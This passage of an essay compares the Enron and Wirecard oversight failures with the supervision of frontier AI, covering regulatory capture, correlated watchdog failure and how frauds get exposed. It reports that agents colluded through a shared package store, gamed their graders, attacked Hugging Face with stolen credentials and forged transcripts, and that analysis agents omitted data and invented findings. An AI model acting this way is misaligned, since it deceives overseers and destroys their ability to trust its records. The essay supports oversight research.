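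The Bundestag's inquiry heard from about 100 witnesses, and its report runs to roughly 4,500 pages. Its verdict on the politicians was partly partisan, because Olaf Scholz, the finance minister, was running for chancellor that September. A lawmaker from Merkel's conservative bloc, the coalition partner of Scholz's Social Democrats, said that Scholz bore political responsibility and that the ministry should have stepped in over the ban (Insurance Journal (2021)). The inquiry showed that the authorities trusted Wirecard too much and its critics too little, but it didn't show that anyone had paid or ordered BaFin to do so.

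By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence for capture is stronger here than in most cases. The ban helped Wirecard and harmed investors, because it lent weight to the company's claim that speculators were attacking it. Wirecard also used the extortion story to seek official protection, and critics were pursued more than once. It is uncertain how much Wirecard caused and how much BaFin would have done anyway. Most likely, this was a weak form of capture, in which BaFin shared Wirecard's view of who the wrongdoers were and so accepted information it should have checked.

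Capture explains much less of the SEC's failure at Enron. According to Congress's audit office, the share of company filings that the SEC reviewed fell from about 21 per cent in 1991 to 8 per cent in 2000, as filings grew faster than staff. Nobody at the agency closely read Enron's later annual reports. Industry pressure also played a part. When the SEC tried in 2000 to stop auditors from selling consulting to their audit clients, the accounting firms lobbied hard, Enron's Kenneth Lay wrote to object, and members of Congress threatened the agency's budget, and the SEC settled for a weaker rule. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission looks worse. In January 1993 it exempted many energy contracts from its oversight, as Enron had asked. Its chair, Wendy Gramm, joined Enron's board five weeks after leaving office. The timing is suspicious, though Gramm had long favoured deregulation and may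 have made the same decision without any prospect of a board seat.

### How close are AI supervisors to the companies?

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has the SEC's problem in a more extreme form because it has little power to compel anyone. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, adding to earlier partnerships. Developers can give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The tests give CAISI its own evidence, which BaFin never had about Wirecard's Asian business, but a developer that dislikes the results can stop taking part.

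The public sees little of this work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists published evaluations only of Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. One innocent explanation is that these models' weights are public, so CAISI can test them without the developers' help or any promise of confidentiality. But in late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, so it is possible to publish results on American models.

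Competition between countries could influence American supervisors in the way that hope for a digital champion influenced German ones. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says the United States is in a race for global dominance and describes itself as a roadmap for winning. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs a programme to promote exports of American AI. CAISI's officials may therefore feel, without being told, that a damning report on an American model would help China.

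Similarly, the British department that houses the AI Security Institute has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services and attracting investment. But the institute has disagreed with Anthropic about why newer Claude models behaved better, which doesn't look like deference.

People also move between these bodies and the companies. Paul Christiano, now on the board of OpenAI's foundation, worked at OpenAI and later led AI safety at CAISI's predecessor. Elizabeth Kelly, the predecessor's first director, went to Anthropic in 2025. The British institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Like METR, it needs people with inside knowledge of frontier models. In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel warns that regulators can't match private pay and that the resulting gap in expertise leaves them open to capture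 through information. The movement of staff can also lead to capture through a shared outlook, even if everyone involved is conscientious.

### Research on how AI companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They asked which channels of influence mattered most in the United States. Experts cited agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, in 15 interviews. They cited direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, the management of information in 9 and the status of technology executives in 7. One expert said that politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

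Most of the experts nevertheless didn't think that companies had captured American AI policy. None described regulators identifying with the AI industry, as Kwak described bank supervisors doing. This is useful evidence against capture because the experts had no obvious reason to play it down. The researchers hadn't approached anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. But there was hardly any AI regulation to capture at the time. Congressional staff already often left for industry, and several experts expected such moves to become a bigger problem once there were rules to enforce.

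The experts worried mainly that rules would be too weak or absent, whereas in Stigler's account established companies seek strict rules to keep out competitors. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Carpenter and Moss's test starts with a statement of the public interest, and it is hard to show that policy has moved away from that interest when people define it in 14 ways.

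A more recent study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Companies and governments most often justified lighter rules by appealing to the national interest or complaining about red tape and stifled innovation. Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency, but state that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. Because their list includes lobbying and the framing of public debate, the study shows many attempts at influence but not how many succeeded.

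These attempts have grown since Wei's interviews. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a February 2026 study by Public Citizen, a consumer group, which reported that one in four federal lobbyists now worked on AI. Birhane and colleagues describe a political fund, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president among others, that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. The fund spends its money on elections, so it could influence a supervisor indirectly, through the legislators who set the supervisor's powers and budget.

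The French AI company Mistral resembles Wirecard in its status as a national champion. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a co-founder and adviser of Mistral. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said he then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some duties. The act as passed still covers general-purpose models, so the lobbying was at most partly successful.

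*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the usual worry about capture by industry is too narrow. It says that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors, and that teachers, doctors, lawyers and the media could also sway an AI regulator, because AI threatens their incomes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives more weight to the industry's influence, arguing that fast change, companies' superior knowledge and the concentration of resources make AI especially prone to capture. Both could be right about different agencies. A body that licenses medical AI will hear from doctors, but one that tests frontier models for hacking ability will get most of its information from a few developers.

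### The framework that the public can't read

The June executive order left the details of its 30-day reviews to a voluntary framework. Officials finished the framework by 1 August and briefed selected companies three days later, but decided not to publish it (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). The government measures a model's hacking ability against classified benchmarks, and the threshold for which models are covered is also classified. The Next Web reported that the framework itself isn't classified, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

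The companies therefore helped shape rules that neither their critics nor their smaller competitors can see. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. In September Axios reported that the framework has no process for companies to tell the public about incidents their models cause before release, although the attack on Hugging Face had shown why such a process might matter.

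Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups wrote to President Trump that the secrecy might "enable regulatory capture" and entrench the largest developers. The groups ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued four agencies for details, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*.

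These are good reasons for concern, but they don't establish capture. Regulators often consult companies on drafts, and hacking tests need to stay secret, as do evaluators' prompts. The framework also leaves out open models, which the big developers would probably have included if they had written it to suit themselves, because those models compete with theirs. The main difficulty is that nobody outside can make Carpenter and Moss's comparison between the industry's wishes and the final text, whereas ESMA could read BaFin's files.

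### The government makes Anthropic withdraw two models

The best evidence against capture is a letter that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed on 12 June 2026. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule covered even Anthropic's foreign employees (Mayer Brown, 2026, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that evening (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

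Two weeks later OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. It said this shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, after the company added safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*). But officials hadn't made clear which changes persuaded them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

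BaFin never did anything like this to Wirecard. A government that can take a leading developer's best products off the market in an evening isn't controlled by the industry, and it evidently can act without giving CAISI powers of its own. In Stigler's theory, a company can also turn the state against its competitors, but OpenAI, the most obvious beneficiary here, soon faced restrictions too.

It's less clear from the episode whether the government acted on good evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government didn't publish the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The Wilson Center writes that the order came after Anthropic's partners reported ways to get around the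 models' safeguards, which would be a legitimate reason for issuing it.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests a different motive. It links the order to a feud that began when Anthropic insisted on limits to the military's use of Claude, after which officials labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI had no such quarrel but was also restricted, which is some evidence against this reading. Without seeing the order and the evidence behind it, outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

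### Is political control a different danger?

A supervisor under political control follows the wishes of the government of the day instead of its task and the evidence, so it can be too harsh or too lenient, depending on whom the government favours. ESMA's guidelines treat political control and capture by companies as separate dangers, and require a supervisor to be independent of both government and companies. At BaFin both pressures favoured Wirecard, because politicians also wanted it to succeed, but in June 2026 political and company pressure conflicted.

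The remedies differ too. Keeping officials away from the companies protects against capture, but not against a minister who dislikes a particular developer. Guarding against the minister requires published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects to the secret testing regime on these grounds, saying it breaches the rule of law. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to hold up a release could extract concessions unrelated to safety, including over what a model may say.

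Political control can also lead back to capture. If a release depends on an official's goodwill rather than known rules, developers have a strong incentive to court that official, and the largest have the most resources to do so. The discretion that let the government act against Anthropic in June might later let it spare a company it likes.

It may also lead developers to tell supervisors less, as heavy fines for self-reported incidents would. After June, a developer whose partners find a way round its safeguards has to consider that reporting this could get the model taken off the market, on grounds the developer can't predict. Published criteria would reduce that fear and let outsiders see when a supervisor had treated a friend more leniently, or a critic more harshly, than its own rules allowed.

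## Why did the watchdogs fail together, and could AI's do the same?

Enron had an auditor, a board, outside lawyers, credit rating agencies, bank analysts and the SEC watching it, and Wirecard had nearly as many watchdogs. Almost all of them missed the fraud, or saw something odd and didn't pursue it. This is correlated failure, in which several watchdogs miss the same problem for a shared reason. Having many watchdogs then gives less protection than it seems to, because the others may not catch what a lenient auditor or captured supervisor misses.

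### Each watchdog relied on another

Much of the apparent checking of Wirecard relied on the same documents, supplied by people with a reason to lie, so EY, FREP and BaFin did not amount to three separate checks. EY accepted papers from Wirecard's partners and trustee as evidence that the cash existed, and investors and banks trusted the accounts because EY had approved them. BaFin waited for FREP, which depended on Wirecard's cooperation and whose examination went on for more than a year without a result.

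Many investors took BaFin's ban on short-selling Wirecard shares as official backing for the company, but BaFin had imposed the ban partly because of an extortion claim from Wirecard's own lawyers. The shares rose by more than 10% on the day of the ban.

In April 2019 EY approved Wirecard's 2018 accounts, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest €900 million. Moody's gave Wirecard an investment-grade credit rating in August, and the next month the company borrowed €500 million from bond investors. Nobody has shown how much the earlier decisions influenced the later ones, but each gave later investors another reason to think that someone had checked the company.

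The chain at Enron is easier to follow because Senate staff interviewed many of the people involved for the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002). The credit rating agencies are the clearest case. They could ask Enron for confidential information, so the market assumed they knew more than anyone else outside the company. But S&P's analysts hadn't read Enron's proxy statement to shareholders, which named the partnership LJM2 and said that Fastow ran it. They assumed that a vague footnote in the annual report referred to other entities they already knew about.

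When Enron told the credit rating agencies that it couldn't separate the profits of its trading business, they accepted the answer. All three rated its debt investment grade until four days before the bankruptcy. Ronald Barone of S&P told senators that "we rely on the audited financial statements" and that his analysts were not forensic accountants.

Andersen, which audited those statements, also relied on others. It asked for lawyers' opinions before it let Enron book some transactions as sales, and such opinions usually take the client's account of the facts as given. Bankers who arranged some of the questionable deals told Congress that lawyers had approved them. Enron's directors relied on management and spent less than an hour on even the most complicated transactions. The SEC, with its small staff, treated auditors and boards as the main defence against fraud.

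In *Understanding Enron*, the law professor John Coffee explains the joint failure differently. He calls auditors, analysts, lawyers and similar professionals "gatekeepers" because they lend their reputations to claims that investors can't easily check. He argues that during the 1990s gatekeepers came to have less to fear from lawsuits, and more to gain, if they went along with managers' misbehaviour. On this account, they failed together because the same change in incentives affected them all.

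This explanation fits the bank analysts very well, because their employers wanted Enron's banking business. When news of Enron's misconduct broke, all 15 analysts who covered the company for major Wall Street firms were recommending its shares. Three weeks later, after Enron had restated more than four years of accounts, ten still were. The explanation fits the rating agencies less well. The companies they rated paid most of their fees, but the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs found that the agencies didn't share the analysts' conflict of interest. The committee's staff put more weight on the agencies' lack of diligence and accountability.

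Coffee himself warns that Enron was too unusual to prove anything about the whole system. A better sign of a wider problem is that 270 American companies corrected their published accounts in 2001, up from three in 1981.

Shared incentives and reliance on other watchdogs' work need different remedies. Better incentives might have made S&P's analysts read the proxy statement, but their judgment would still have rested largely on Andersen's audit. It is reasonable for analysts to rely on auditors, because they can't re-audit every company themselves. But it is a mistake to treat a conclusion that rests on someone else's work as independent confirmation of that work.

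### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose three watchdogs each miss 20 per cent of serious problems. If they fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the chance that all three miss the same problem is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent.

Now suppose that in 10 per cent of cases all three fail together because they share a blind spot, such as accepting the same forged document. Each still misses 20 per cent overall, so anyone judging them one at a time would see no difference.

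1. The shared blind spot accounts for 10 of each watchdog's 20 percentage points.
2. The other 10 points come from the remaining 90 per cent of cases. In those cases each watchdog therefore misses 10 in 90, or about 11 per cent.
3. In those same cases, all three miss the problem by chance about 0.14 per cent of the time (0.11 × 0.11 × 0.11).
4. The overall chance that all three miss a problem is 10 per cent plus nine-tenths of 0.14 per cent, which is about 10.1 per cent.

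That is more than twelve times the chance for independent watchdogs. The same method gives the effect of adding a fourth.

| Watchdogs | Chance that all of them miss a problem |
|---|---|
| Three independent ones, each missing 20 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| Four independent ones, each missing 20 per cent | 0.16 per cent |
| Three with a shared blind spot | 10.1 per cent |
| Four with a shared blind spot | 10.0 per cent |
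| Three with a shared blind spot, plus an independent one that misses half of all problems | 5.1 per cent |

Adding a fourth watchdog with the same blind spot as the others barely reduces how often they all fail together, while adding a much less reliable one that works from different evidence cuts that rate in half.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for auditors or AI evaluators. But shared failures would matter even if they were much rarer. If they made up only a tenth of each watchdog's misses instead of half, about 2.6 per cent of problems would still get past all three, about three times as many as if the watchdogs failed independently.

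Engineers call this common-cause failure. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the seal around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled emergency cooling systems meant to back one another up. Safety engineers now try to estimate what share of a component's failures will also affect its backups.

People who work separately don't necessarily make independent mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. Each version was very reliable, but the versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some parts of the task were hard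 for everyone.

Adding watchdogs can make oversight worse if each one tries less hard because the others are there. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned of this in a 2004 article about guards at nuclear sites. If three independent watchdogs each missed 20 per cent of problems, together they would miss 0.8 per cent. If adding a fourth led them all to relax until each missed 40 per cent, together they would miss about 2.6 per cent. Barone's answer to the senators suggests that something similar happened at S&P.

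### Where AI's watchdogs overlap

AI evaluators could most easily come to share a blind spot by relying on evidence from developers. METR, Apollo and the government institutes all get unreleased models from the developers, so they could all be wrong if the public later receives a different version, or if a model behaves better because it recognises a test. Brundage and colleagues put the best current assessments at the lowest of their four assurance levels, where assessors rely most heavily on what the company tells them. They want the leading developers to move soon to the next level, where auditors would take less on trust and examine the whole company.

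Evaluators can also make the same mistake because they share a flawed test. In ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, a model must break into a piece of software using one particular weakness. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks can't be done using that weakness. Every evaluator who didn't know this would take failures on those tasks as a sign of limited ability.

Evaluators who all test in the same way can also miss the same dangers. In July 2026, hundreds of copies of OpenAI's models worked together to attack Hugging Face, a danger that tests of one copy at a time would probably not have revealed. Evaluators who share funders, friends and former employers may also have the same worries and overlook the same dangers.

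Evaluators increasingly use AI models to do the checking, because people can't read everything that AI models now produce. This could be another reason for evaluators to fail together, one that had no counterpart at Enron or Wirecard.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the largest public example so far of AI models helping to investigate other AI models. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) to work on ExploitGym. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

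The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, most of them about ways to cheat. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were trying to fool the program that would score them. About 700 agents later attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them longer than a shelf of books. One person would have needed decades to read it all, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

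GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. It made up about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and an unreleased research model made up nearly all the rest. METR didn't catch its analysis agents lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had lied.

The investigators checked the AI's work in several ways:

- They read selected passages themselves, though these were hard to understand without a lot of context.
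- They picked 100 messages at random and traced them back to the transcripts of the agents that had sent them. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.
- They had to reconstruct when many of the actions took place, and compared their method's results with 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- They pointed out gaps in the data after their early visits. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, and it later provided a much fuller set.

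These checks caught some serious mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the episode, but it was also too lenient and suggested that the earlier account might have been too harsh, because the other attackers had approved the submission.

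The attacking agents had also tampered with the evidence. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained such fakes. All the fakes that METR found were small experiments, but its AI searches missed some of them at first, and better fakes would be harder to spot. The people who gave EY forged papers knew the truth, but here the models under investigation had altered the record, so OpenAI's own staff could have been fooled along with the outsiders.

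Hugging Face provided one useful check from outside OpenAI. It separately reported that it had cut the agents off on 13 July, which matched the transcripts. Like the banks in the Wirecard case, it had its own records.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names CrowdStrike (a security company), METR and Redwood as outside participants, but their involvement doesn't amount to three independent confirmations. CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's main findings. METR and Redwood carried out one joint investigation using OpenAI's data, and OpenAI drew on their work in its own analysis. Neither METR nor Redwood saw OpenAI's report before it came out or checked its claims.

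OpenAI and METR also agreed on the investigation's scope, which excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. METR wrote that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this concern had influenced some decisions during drafting, though it stood by its conclusions.

METR was unusually frank about all of this, so its readers can see which findings rest on AI analysis that nobody fully checked, and can trust those findings less. Investors in Enron got no such help. On 2 November 2001, S&P's Barone said publicly that he had great confidence there were "no more surprises to come", although Enron's managers had told him they didn't know what else might turn up.

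### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Using several AI models to check one another would help a great deal if they missed different things. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how much single models miss by giving recent models transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled for misbehaviour. When set to raise a false alarm on 5 per cent of innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability.

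Even that rate of false alarms would be unmanageable in a large search. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, people would have had to check roughly 24 million by hand.

A 20 per cent miss rate for sandbagging matches the worked example, so it matters a lot whether different auditors miss the same cases. Hall and Thompson haven't yet answered that, but others have studied whether models make the same mistakes in general.

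*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on a Stanford leaderboard, compared with 33 per cent if they had been guessing at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for guessing.

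Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to share their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. After controlling for accuracy, they found that having the same developer raised two models' agreement by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and only 2 on Stanford's. An evaluator who switches to a rival company's model may therefore remove less of the shared error than hoped.

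Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market similar to the example of the three watchdogs. Twenty firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If every firm ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so shared error doesn't explain the whole gap.

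Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied models that judge other models. Raw agreement can overstate how alike two models are, because good models often agree just by both being right. If two unrelated models are each right 90 per cent of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A standard measure therefore takes the agreement beyond that level and divides it by the maximum possible beyond it. A pair that were both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of questions would score 0.5, because 9 points is half of the 18 available. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement.

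Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge answers from 39 others. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67 per cent correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the Qwen model 41 per cent. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

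These results are limited evidence about auditing, because the questions were short and the models are now old. Faulty answer keys may also explain some of the agreement, since two good models will then give the same right answer and both be marked wrong. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6 per cent of the questions in MMLU, the source of both leaderboards' questions, contained errors. But that is too few to explain most of the agreement Kim and colleagues found, and faulty keys wouldn't make judges favour models like themselves.

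If models share blind spots, asking five of them to review a transcript could give false comfort, as a fourth watchdog did in the example. A human who reads only a small random sample might add more, as long as they work from the original transcript and not the models' summary.

### Are AI's watchdogs more varied?

AI's watchdogs are arguably less likely to fail together than Enron's were. They include non-profits, university researchers, government institutes and security companies, which have different skills and answer to different people. Enron's watchdogs mostly worked from the same audited accounts, and nobody outside the company could test its partnerships. Anyone can use a released AI model and report what it does. CAISI also has classified tests that private evaluators can't see and so can't copy.

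AI watchdogs also disagree with developers in public, as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute have both done with Anthropic. At Enron, the rating agencies, the bank analysts and Andersen all publicly supported the company until its last weeks. Public disagreement is good evidence that watchdogs aren't just repeating one another.

This variety is greater for released models than for models a company uses only internally, which may be the most dangerous. The public can't test an internal model, such as the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. METR, CrowdStrike and a government institute differ in other ways, but they would all have to ask the developer for access to such a model and its records.

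Specialisation can also give a false impression of backup. If one evaluator tests for hacking, another for biological weapons and another for deception, a developer can truthfully say that three outside groups examined its model, even though only one looked for each danger. If each misses 20 per cent of the problems in its own field, the chance of missing a biological danger is 20 per cent. It would fall to 0.8 per cent if all three tested for that danger equally well and their errors were independent.

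An experiment with planted problems could show how often evaluators miss the same ones. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran a small one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, but most outside evaluators have about the same access as the fourth team, and three more teams with that access might well have failed too.

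In a larger version, researchers could plant several kinds of flaws in models and give the same models to METR, Apollo, the government institutes and a few AI auditors. The results would show which flaws each evaluator missed. A government or developer choosing a second evaluator could then pick one that tends to catch what the first misses, even if its overall score is lower.

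## Who did uncover the frauds, and does AI have such people?

Most of the people who exposed Enron and Wirecard had no official duty to check them. They were investors who stood to gain if the shares fell, newspaper and magazine reporters, and a lawyer whose mother wrote to journalists without his knowledge.

### Enron: reporters, a short seller and a memo

In July 2000 a source told Jonathan Weil, a reporter in Texas, to look into Enron. Weil spent two months learning the accounting rules for energy contracts, and in September he reported that much of the energy traders' profit was based on their own estimates and had brought in no cash. The article ran only in the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal (Sherman, 2002, *Enron*).

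The short seller James Chanos read Enron's annual filing for 1999. He told the U.S. House of Representatives in February 2002 that Enron was earning about 7 per cent a year on its capital before tax, while that capital probably cost it closer to 9 per cent. On those figures, Enron wasn't really making money, even with an accounting method that made its profits look larger. Chanos also read the footnotes about Fastow's partnerships repeatedly but couldn't work out how the partnerships affected Enron, and he noticed that senior executives were selling their own shares. His firm began betting against Enron in November 2000.

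Chanos then tipped off Bethany McLean of Fortune magazine. Skilling called McLean's questions unethical and hung up, and Lay rang the managing editor to hint that the magazine should drop the story. Fortune published it in March 2001 under the headline "Is Enron Overpriced?"

Skilling's sudden resignation that August made two more Wall Street Journal reporters, Rebecca Smith and John Emshwiller, suspicious. They started reading Enron's accounts, and people close to the company gave documents to the newspaper. In October, Smith and Emshwiller linked Enron's losses to the partnerships and reported that Fastow had made millions from them. Smith had written admiringly about Enron's profits only the year before, so the press had also helped build the company's reputation.

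Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow, is often called the Enron whistleblower, but the public didn't hear of her warnings until January 2002, after the bankruptcy. She had told Lay in August 2001 that the Raptors owed Enron more than $700 million and that Enron's own shareholders would bear the loss. She testified to the U.S. House of Representatives that she hadn't dared to confront Skilling or Fastow, and that Fastow, according to another executive, wanted to fire her when he learned of her warning. Many people at Enron knew about the arrangement, but few saw it as a reason to act. Colleagues had explained it to Watkins calmly because they assumed that some accounting rule allowed it.

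### Wirecard: suspicion first, documents later

A short seller in Australia alerted Dan McCrum of the Financial Times to Wirecard in 2015, according to GIJN's *How the Financial Times Exposed a Billion-Dollar Fraud*. McCrum published a blog post that linked to a dossier of short sellers' claims, and legal threats from Wirecard stalled his reporting for more than a year. After that he used short sellers as secret sources and tested their claims against company registries.

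The inside evidence came from Pav Gill, whom Wirecard hired in 2017 as its first in-house lawyer for Asia and the Pacific. Two employees soon told Gill that colleagues were falsifying the accounts. An internal investigation found faked contracts and invoices, but Marsalek took control of it. In September 2018, Wirecard made Gill choose between resigning and being fired. Gill told the Financial Times, in an interview republished by the NZ Herald, that he had kept incriminating data "just as a shield" and hadn't known what to do with it. His mother, Sokhbir Kaur, wrote to several journalists under an alias in October 2018 (Singapore Management University, 2023). The first article appeared about four months later.

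McCrum's colleague Stefania Palma went to the Manila office of one of Wirecard's most important partners. She found that the partner shared the office with a tour bus company and that nobody there seemed to process payments.

Wirecard's supervisory board commissioned KPMG's special audit in response to this reporting, according to FinTech Futures' *KPMG’s Wirecard audit fails to verify payments processing profits*. NZ Herald's *KPMG unable to verify Wirecard's third-party profits* reports that KPMG worked for six months with late access, no original bank records and partner firms that wouldn't cooperate. On the morning the report arrived, Wirecard (2020) announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounts. This was a very favorable summary, since KPMG could not confirm that the revenue existed. But Wirecard also had to let investors read what KPMG had written, and the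 shares lost about a quarter of their value that day.

Wirecard paid KPMG, just as it paid EY, but KPMG had a specific allegation to test and knew that reporters and investors were waiting for the answer. Under the same pressure, EY found the shortfall within two months, about five years after the first tip to McCrum.

### Who usually finds fraud?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, looked at 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first revealed it. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's management or board.

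| Who revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17 per cent |
| Short sellers | 14.5 per cent |
| Financial analysts | about 14 per cent |
| News media | 13 per cent |
| Industry regulators (not the SEC) | 13 per cent |
| Auditors | 10.5 per cent |
| The SEC | 7 per cent |

The short sellers' share is partly a guess. Short sellers rarely identify themselves, so Dyck and colleagues inferred their role from unusual jumps in bets against a company. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24 per cent. They credit the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, not Watkins, with exposing Enron.

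Auditors had little incentive to speak up. Half of those who revealed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 per cent of those who audited a fraudulent company and said nothing.

External audit looks even weaker in more recent figures. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated. External audits first detected 2 per cent of them, although 83 per cent of the victims had their accounts audited. Tips detected 43 per cent, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Most of these cases were thefts by staff, with a median loss of $104,000, and only 6 per cent involved false accounts, so they are weaker evidence about companies like Enron than the 2010 study is.

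Both sets of figures count only frauds that somebody found. If a careful auditor makes a company correct its accounts before publication, or the prospect of an audit deters a manager from cheating, no scandal follows and the auditor gets no credit. The figures also omit undiscovered frauds, and there may be many.

Andersen's collapse gave researchers a way to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Its former clients all had to find new auditors and came under closer scrutiny. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the extra misconduct found at these companies to infer that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate ranges from 29 to 52 per cent, depending on what counts as fraud.

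### Can AI employees speak up?

To expose a fraud, an employee needs evidence, a reason to act and some protection afterwards. Employees of AI developers have access to the evidence. They can see test results that the company leaves out of a system card, and they know when a manager cancels a test.

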